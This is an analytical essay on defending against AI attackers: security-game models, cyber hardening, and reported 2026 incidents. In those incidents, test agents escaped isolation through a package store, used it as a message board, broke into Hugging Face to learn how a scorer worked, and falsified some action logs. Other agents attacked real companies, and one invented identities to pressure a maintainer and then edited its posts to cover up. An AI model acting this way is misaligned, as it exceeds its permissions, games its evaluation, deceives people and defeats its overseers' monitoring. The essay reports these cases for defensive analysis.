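A perfectly rational attacker picks the target with the highest U_i. People often don't, and the quantal response model describes their errors by making the probability of an attack on target i proportional to exp(λU_i):

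q_i = exp(λU_i) / (exp(λU_1) + … + exp(λU_n)).

With λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and with a very large λ he almost always picks the best target. In between, he makes mistakes that lose him a little payoff more often than mistakes that lose him a lot. At λ = 0.76, which researchers estimated from human players, he chooses a payoff of 3 over one of 2 in 68 percent of cases, and a payoff of 5 over one of 2 in 91 percent.

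Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 10 and 4 to both sides. The defender loses a target's full value if it is attacked while unguarded, and nothing if it is attacked while guarded. If the guard spends a share x of his time at the more valuable target and the rest at the other, the expected loss is 10(1 − x) from an attack on the first and 4x from an attack on the second.

A defender who believes that the attacker chooses at random minimizes the average of these, 5 − 3x. He therefore keeps the guard at the larger target all the time and expects a loss of 2. An attacker who optimizes will attack the smaller target, which is never guarded, and cause a loss of 4. To minimize the worst case, the defender sets 10(1 − x) equal to 4x. This gives x = 5/7, or about 71 percent, and an expected loss of about 2.86 whichever target the attacker chooses.

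A third plan minimizes the expected loss against an attacker with λ = 0.76.

| Guard's time at the larger target | Loss, random attacker | Loss, attacker with λ = 0.76 | Loss, optimizing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (tuned to a random attacker) | 2.00 | 3.82 | 4.00 |
| 76% (tuned to λ = 0.76) | 2.73 | 2.80 | 3.02 |
| 71% (worst-case plan) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Guarding only the larger target beats the worst-case plan only when λ is below about 0.23, so it is a bad idea even against a rather careless attacker. Tuning the patrol to human-like error reduces the defender's loss by 0.06 if the estimate of λ is right, but increases it by 0.17 if the attacker optimizes perfectly.

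Predicting the attacker can help the defender much more when the two sides value targets differently. A defender who knows that terrorists have no interest in a warehouse can leave it unguarded. Under the worst-case plan, also called maximin, the defender would guard it anyway, because that plan doesn't take into account what the attacker wants.

### Experiments with human attackers

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, 2013) tested several kinds of patrol on people recruited online. Each participant chose one of eight gates to attack, modeled on the eight terminals at the Los Angeles airport, while three guards protected the gates at random. Participants saw each gate's reward and penalty in points and the probability that it was guarded, and they earned a cent per point. The experiment used seven sets of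 payoffs, and at least 80 people played against each patrol.

The patrols tuned to human error used BRQR ("best response to quantal response"), with λ set to 0.55 or 0.76 based on earlier players' choices. Both versions did significantly better than maximin in all seven sets of payoffs, and better than a patrol designed for a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven. Maximin wasted guards on gates few people would choose, although its results varied least from one attacker to the next.

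A defender who overestimates attackers' rationality is vulnerable to foolish attacks. One gate offered the attacker a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10. Two other methods assumed that attackers would choose almost optimally, so they covered that gate at most 5 percent of the time. About 10 percent of the participants attacked it anyway, and each success cost the defender 6 points.

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced MATCH, a method that needs no model of human error. MATCH assumes that the attacker will pick his best target but limits the damage if he picks another. The defender's extra loss can be at most β times what the attacker gives up by choosing that other target. With β = 1, if the attacker loses 2 points by a mistake, the defender can lose at most 2 points more than planned. A very large β produces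 the patrol for a perfectly rational attacker, and β = 0 gives the same guarantee as maximin.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR in 8,823 games played by 363 people, using 104 sets of payoffs. MATCH did significantly better in two of the four sets taken from earlier work and about equally well in the other two. In the 100 new sets, it did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in 52. The quantal response model had failed to fit people's choices in 83 of the 100. They then estimated λ separately for 15 of the sets in which MATCH had done better, and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. With these values, MATCH still did better in 8 of the 15 and worse in none.

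Nguyen, Yang and colleagues replied in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* that the model was based on a wrong assumption about what people want. They replaced the expected payoff with a simple weighted sum of the probability of a guard, the reward and the penalty, on the theory that people use rules of thumb. The new model fitted 51 percent of the payoff sets, compared with 8 percent for the old one. A patrol tuned to the new model beat MATCH in 13 of 22 sets and lost in one.

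They also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The tuned patrol beat the one designed for perfect rationality in 19 of the 22 sets, so even professionals made mistakes that a defender could exploit. The experts' estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. But the tuned patrol's lead over MATCH shrank to six wins against three losses. The small number of experts may partly explain this, since it makes significant differences harder to find.

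These results support tuning defenses to human error when the attackers are human. Against an AI agent, MATCH looks safer because it is designed for an optimizing attacker and still limits the damage if the attacker behaves oddly. But both BRQR and MATCH require the defender to know the attacker's payoffs. Against a misaligned agent with a hidden goal, the defender might have to fall back on maximin, which requires knowing only the defender's own losses. Participants in these experiments lost more to the other defenses than to maximin because the experimenters knew what the participants wanted.

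### How closely AI models optimize

Nobody has published comparable experiments with current AI agents as the attackers, but researchers have tested how models choose between gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five of nine models took 94 to 99.9 percent of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure option, and at most 10 percent of those that were worth less. In prospect theory, a standard account of human choice, people weigh losses a little more than twice as heavily as equal gains. The estimates for the models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 times. Some models chose badly, however, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which took 32 percent of the good gambles and 23 percent of the bad ones.

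Newer models do not simply maximize expected value either. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol was indifferent to risk at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8 percent of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk. The models may have learned this caution from human writing. Their caution is also a much smaller departure from optimal choice than attacking a heavily guarded gate for 1 point.

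Anticipating an opponent is a different skill. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) estimated that OpenAI's o1 reasoned about three steps ahead in guessing games, compared with just under two for human subjects. But *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that even reasoning models sometimes struggled to adapt in rock-paper-scissors or the prisoner's dilemma. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best.

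It is hard to assign AI attackers a single λ. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a quantal-response-type model to 22 language models in 13 games and found that reasoning models led in most of the games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, advise against treating such numbers as a measure of rationality. One problem is that λ depends on the payoff scale, so doubling every payoff halves the fitted value. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) puts human estimates at 4 to 16 for payoffs between 0 and 1. The 0.76 from the airport game, where payoffs ran from −10 to 10, is equivalent to about 15 on that scale.

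The wording of a task can also affect an agent's behavior. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the description of a bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 percent to about 65 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. A defender who measured an agent's mistakes in one setting would therefore know little about its mistakes in another.

### The Mossad comparison

The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from computer scientist James Mickens to argue that ordinary security would fail against a superintelligence. In *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), he writes that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad". In his telling, a good password and some common sense will probably protect you from anyone except the Mossad, which would replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium and which no defense can stop.

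Mickens was making fun of colleagues who design defenses against exotic attackers when they could be helping people choose better passwords. His advice was more or less to forget about the Mossad. The AI Futures Project keeps the distinction but concludes that we should keep the Mossad from wanting to kill us in the first place. For AI, this means making sure that a superintelligence has no wish to harm people. The project argues that relying on downstream defenses instead would be like counting on a web browser's encryption to stop the Mossad.

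The serious argument behind the joke is that a hostile superintelligence would violate three assumptions of ordinary security: that defenders know who their friends are, that enemies have limited resources, and that the legal order will last. The assumption about resources could fail long before superintelligence. If tailored attacks become cheap, as Zhuo and colleagues expect, a small clinic may face attacks that once only a government could afford. The assumption about friends could also fail early, if a defender replaces his spam filter with an AI agent whose loyalty he can't verify. The legal order is much harder to overturn. If an agent robs a bank, the police and data center owners can still look for it. Only an AI able to overpower or control governments would remove this protection.

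States defend themselves against foreign intelligence services by vetting their staff, limiting what each person can see, and keeping secret networks separate from the internet. These measures are expensive, slow down everyone's work, and sometimes fail badly. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for almost nine years before his arrest in 1994 and passed two polygraph tests during that time. The CIA survived, but a hospital or a water company could not afford even this imperfect protection.

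Some defenses that states buy would also be of little use against AI. IARPA's *ReSCIND* (2024) says the program's results should help protect national security systems, so the United States is paying for defenses against very capable attackers. But the program's defenses work by exploiting human biases and limitations. Vetting and divided access carry over better to AI because they are designed for insiders who may be both capable and disloyal.

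Treating every attacker as either the Mossad or harmless also hides most of the useful choices. Gallagher, Barradas and Santos (2023) similarly argue that designers of anonymity software may miss reasonable compromises between security and usefulness because they usually plan for an attacker who can watch the whole network. Even Mickens's table of threats puts organized criminals between the jealous former partner and the Mossad. The AI agents of 2026 belong somewhere in that middle range, where better defenses can change the outcome.

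The comparison is least persuasive as evidence about how capable AI will become. Mickens's joke assumes that the Mossad wins, and it wins using drones, uranium and people on the ground, which a program on a server would first have to acquire. If an AI were as far ahead of its opponents as the Mossad is ahead of an ordinary email user, ordinary security would be nearly useless. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that such a gap will open, because they expect defenders to have AI too.

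## What AI agents did to real defenses in 2026

Until 2026, there was little evidence of how AI agents would fare against real organizations' defenses. That year, agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked the computers of outside companies. Nobody had planned these attacks, so the companies faced them with their existing defenses.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest attack grew out of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To pass, an agent must retrieve a piece of secret data from a target program. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers. The agents could still reach one shared service, an internal store of software packages.

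The trouble began during training, well before the break-in, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the package store on May 12 asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board.

| Date | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in the package store | An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity around this time |
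| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store | An alert led OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws |
| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again, started a new message board and found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in public data | OpenAI did not notice |
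| July 11–16 | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | Regained control of the store and entered other OpenAI research systems | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the runs and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator-level access in several server clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. In a later reconstruction, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

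### How the agents pooled what they learned

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate, partly because the investigators had to rely on AI models for much of the analysis.

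Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever found the board. But of the 533 agents active on it during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help their "peers". The copies were therefore far from independent, and a defender could not have estimated the danger by studying one agent in isolation and multiplying by 1,200.

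One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. The agents agreed on signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work, though they sometimes duplicated effort or came into conflict.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A human gang would have trouble finding members willing to be caught so that the others could learn. Other agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the same results, even with much more time.

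The agents were trying to get a passing score. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data for any task without breaking into the target. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for earlier test runs that could show how the scorer worked.

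As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without attacking anyone. The agents' mistake shows how hard it can be to predict their targets. A security team that asked who might want to attack Hugging Face, and why, would have thought of thieves and spies long before agents with a false belief about an exam. The methods that derive attack probabilities from an attacker's aims would have given little warning of this attack.

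### What slowed the agents and what caught them

The block on direct internet access forced the agents to find another way out, and they found one through the package store, which OpenAI had provided so that they would not need the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the store on July 6. The repairs stopped the old methods, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but agents got back on the internet through a different weakness just under two days after the rebuild. The repairs kept them from regaining administrator control for about a week, until they found another previously unknown flaw on July 13.

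The agents switched between routes to the same goal much faster than people switched between targets in the studies of crime and terrorism. Each repair had some value, since two days is enough time to stop a program. OpenAI did not use the time because its leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, the day after the rebuild.

OpenAI had also missed a better chance to stop the agents. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and a way into the network. They did not remove the agents, so the agents' chance of eventual success stayed high. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known methods of control would have prevented the incident. But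 it shows that a well-funded company with working alarms may fail to apply them.

Hugging Face detected the break-in with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The software flagged the intrusion because several signals fitted together, though no single alert had revealed it. By then the agents had moved through several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

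It is unclear how much this response helped end the attack. Early on July 12, many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs ended. The agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer. A human group with the same access would probably have stayed longer.

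What an agent learned could still be used after its run ended. On July 19, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator control. An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

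The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies did not realize they were investigating the same attack until that contact, nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym entirely, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack.

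### What the missing safeguards change

The test left out several protections that OpenAI's customers would have had when using these models. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software from ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a model in ordinary use would attack someone. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and its agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

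The missing safeguards matter much less for judging Hugging Face's defenses, because those defenses would have to stop this kind of attacker whenever a model's own safeguards failed.

OpenAI's estimates of what its safeguards would have done also come from replaying an attack by agents that had never encountered those safeguards. The survey *Agentic AI Security* warned that AI model defenses that pass fixed tests often fail once the tester adapts to them.

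The agents were probably easier to catch because their aim was narrow. They researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. But in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. An agent trying to remain inside Hugging Face would have had good reason to move more slowly and attract less attention.

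### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, the agents did have internet access and could use it without breaking out of anything.

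In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems.

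The third incident involved an internal research model. When it could not reach its assigned target, it scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one. It later noticed that this machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

These attacks needed much less skill than the one on Hugging Face. Claude got in by basic means, such as weak passwords, and the two victims that Anthropic was able to reach by July 30 had not noticed the attacks. Ordinary precautions would probably have kept it out of some of these systems. This is mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because the standard defenses were relevant but real companies did not have them in place.

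In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The attack had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude said it believed that everything it saw was simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said. It instead attributed the behavior to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

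The new diagnosis rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more willing to admit that it might cause harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

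In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop its attack as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers restarted the model from earlier points in its run, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance. A company under attack can't count on an agent to withdraw, even when the company is obviously real.

Anthropic then checked which of its newer safeguards would have caught the agents. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably detected the behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 attack because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The monitor failed even though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

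In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these numbers to the real world because the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

Most of this analysis is Anthropic's assessment of its own products. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. METR's publications about Anthropic that autumn covered other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a risk report Anthropic wrote in August, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration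 at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was about AI's effect on the speed of research.

### Agents that tried to deceive people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. It counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

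In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

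Human review therefore held up against an agent that adapted its story. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on someone being alert. One success against one agent is also weak evidence that review would work for a maintainer who receives hundreds of such requests.

Some of these agents also shared what they had learned. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Nobody had given the agents a way to communicate, here or at OpenAI. Keeping copies of a model separate may therefore require closing every place where one could leave something for another to find.

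AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin doing the same on July 19. AISI's problem was much smaller, but its staff also declared an incident as soon as they saw what one agent had done, before they understood the rest.

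Two other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Attempts that nobody reported

The known incidents are a biased sample of what agents have tried. A company that blocks an attack may never learn that an AI agent was behind it, and has little reason to publicize it if it does, so counting only known break-ins makes defenses look weaker than they are. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but few organizations have published even initial results like these.

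Successful attacks can also stay hidden, which makes defenses look stronger than they are. The victims of Anthropic's agents had to learn of the break-ins from Anthropic, which looked for them only because OpenAI had come forward. Anthropic could find the attacks because it had kept a full record of what its agents did and thought. If an agent ran on a stranger's computer, the victim would have only the victim's own logs.

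The rates in these reports are hard to compare for a similar reason. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI saw unauthorized actions in one run out of 12. AISI gave all of its agents a way onto the internet, but many of Anthropic's may never have had one. So Anthropic's low rate may reflect how rarely its agents could reach the internet more than how they behaved when they could.

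## Cyber hardening: patching, isolation and verified software

Claude got into some of its victims' systems in 2026 through weak passwords, which any company can fix. The OpenAI agents that took over the package store used previously unknown flaws. To defend against attacks like theirs, a company has to find such flaws first or limit the harm an intruder can do by exploiting them.

### Finding the flaws first

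When someone reports a flaw in a program, the maintainers write a corrected version, called a patch, which every user has to install. This works mainly because few attackers can find a new flaw, and those who learn about one from the patch need time to build an attack. The industry's disclosure convention relies on both limits. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users can update before attackers learn the details.

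An adaptive agent could search its target's software for flaws that nobody has reported. It could also compare a patched program with the old version, work out what changed, and attack organizations that haven't installed the patch.

Proponents answer that defenders can search for bugs too, as they have long done with fuzzers. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these tools helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems and the defense side paid for most of the tools. Google's OSS-Fuzz, for example, has tested important open-source projects continuously since 2016, according to the Atlantic Council. Google later added language models to its fuzzing tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. When computer worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading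 shopping sites and search engines.

Fuzzing is an imperfect precedent because a fuzzer only finds inputs that crash a program. Attackers used to need expert labor to turn a crash into a break-in, while defenders only had to fix the crash. AI agents can now do much of the attackers' work too.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense (*My response to AI 2027*, 2025). Once everyone has good bug-finding agents, developers will run them on each code change and fix the bugs before release. An attacker's agent would then be searching a program that an equally good agent had already searched.

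He accepts that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs in the short term. He also expects bugs to persist where it is hard to specify what a program should do, and in products where security matters little, because companies will use cheaper programming to write more code. He doesn't think either exception covers the systems that keep people alive. He argues that if a hundred million superintelligent AI copies could not write secure code for those systems, superintelligence would be much weaker than the AI 2027 scenario assumes. This is a fair reply to the scenario, but it holds only if defenders also have such copies and enough time to replace the old code.

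Buterin's evidence includes a graph of bugs per thousand lines of code over time. GPT Deep Research, an AI tool, compiled the survey behind the graph, so the trend depends on which studies it included and how it combined figures that may not be comparable. The graph also assumes top-quality security techniques, which many organizations don't use.

A more basic problem is that bug rates count only the bugs someone has found. Using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Most of that increase probably came from better search than worse code. A falling bug rate before 2026 might therefore partly reflect how hard the remaining bugs were to find. Mozilla's experience does support Buterin's mechanism, though, since a well-staffed developer found and fixed hundreds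 of flaws.

Even a very low flaw rate can leave many flaws in a large program. At one flaw per 100,000 lines, a program of ten million lines has 100 flaws.

### How many flaws a defender has to remove

Suppose an attacker would find each of those 100 flaws with probability 0.5. The defender searches first and removes each flaw with probability r. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender misses it and the attacker finds it, which has probability 0.5 × (1 − r). If the searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one surviving flaw is

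P = 1 − (1 − 0.5 × (1 − r))^100.

Some attacks need a flaw in each of two programs, such as a web server and the software that isolates it from the rest of the machine. If both programs start with 100 flaws and the defender searches both equally well, the attacker has the same chance, P, of finding a flaw in each, and the chance that the attack succeeds is P × P.

| Share of flaws removed | Average number left | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding one in each of two programs |
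|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 39% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% |

Removing 90 percent of the flaws barely helps against this attacker, and the second layer doesn't help until both programs are nearly free of flaws. The same work would help much more against a less capable attacker, who finds each flaw with probability 0.01. It would lower that attacker's chance of success from 63 to about 10 percent.

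In practice the two searches overlap, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose 80 of the flaws are shallow and 20 are deep. The attacker finds a shallow flaw with probability 0.6 and a deep one with probability 0.1, which still averages 0.5. The defender removes all the shallow flaws and half of the deep ones, 90 percent in total. Each deep flaw then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of remaining and being found by the attacker. The chance that this happens for at least one flaw is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, compared with 99 percent if the searches were independent. If both sides ran the same tool and it always found the same flaws, the chance would be zero.

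An adaptive agent would try to reduce the overlap. If it knew which tools the defender used, it could look for the kinds of flaws those tools miss. Suppose the agent found deep flaws with probability 0.9 and shallow ones with probability 0.4. The average would still be 0.5, but the agent would almost certainly find a flaw the defender had missed. Buterin's endgame therefore requires the defender to find nearly every flaw that any attacker would find.

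### What AI has found and what people have fixed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated defense in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for planted flaws and patched them without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

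*SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, reports that a standard fuzzer could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The AI systems found 22 that the fuzzer could not, but missed some that it could, often for mundane reasons such as running out of disk space. Much of this trouble came from one large program, the network analyzer Wireshark. A defender would do better to run both kinds of tool than to replace the fuzzer.

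Patching was harder. Two simple AI agents received the inputs that triggered each flaw and were asked to repair it. Human reviewers checked the patches that passed every automatic test, and judged 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other to be wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did or added a new bug. Running the agents cost about $341 in total, while the human review took two person-weeks.

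Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best models. The contest's winner did better, with 84 percent of its patches correct. But if a defender found all 100 flaws in the example above and patched them with that accuracy, about 16 would remain, and the attacker would almost certainly find one.

Project Glasswing is a much larger effort. Anthropic (2026) launched it on April 7 with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, which used the unreleased Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source programs, and publishes what happens to those findings. Anthropic gave these totals on November 2:

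| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. As of May, they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one includes minor flaws and many reports were still recent. But maintainers clearly weren't catching up. In May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

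Critics judge the results more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to Anthropic's own data, where 217 entries have the status "fixed" but maintainers have released patches for 629 reported flaws. He also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

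Report quality is part of the problem. The 94 percent confirmation rate covers only the sixth of the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without that review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for them. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. That count comes from a LinkedIn post by curl's lead developer. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings.

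Cornelißen runs his own small AI-assisted search, which checks each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. He attributes the difference to the checking, which also limits how many flaws the search can report.

The open-source figures leave out most of Glasswing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim, based on a survey of some partners, that the project found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Companies can usually fix their own code faster than volunteers can. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. But outsiders can't tell how much safer the partners' software is without a count of how many of the 129,000 flaws they have fixed.

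VulnCheck also found evidence of attacks on only two of 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It might equally mean that patches arrived in time. Attackers have always ignored most published flaws because each attack took effort to build, but that may change as attacks take less effort.

A backlog of unpatched flaws is most dangerous if attackers find the same ones. In June VulnCheck expected other AI-assisted researchers to rediscover many of them, and it later cited about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's records as support. But these duplicates don't measure how often outsiders find the same flaws, because *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

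### How long defenders have

Many security firms now warn that attacks come before patches. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) cites estimates from the security company Mandiant that in 2018, attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after its disclosure. By 2024 the average had fallen below zero. The latest figure is minus seven days, meaning that attacks in Mandiant's data began, on average, a week before a patch was available.

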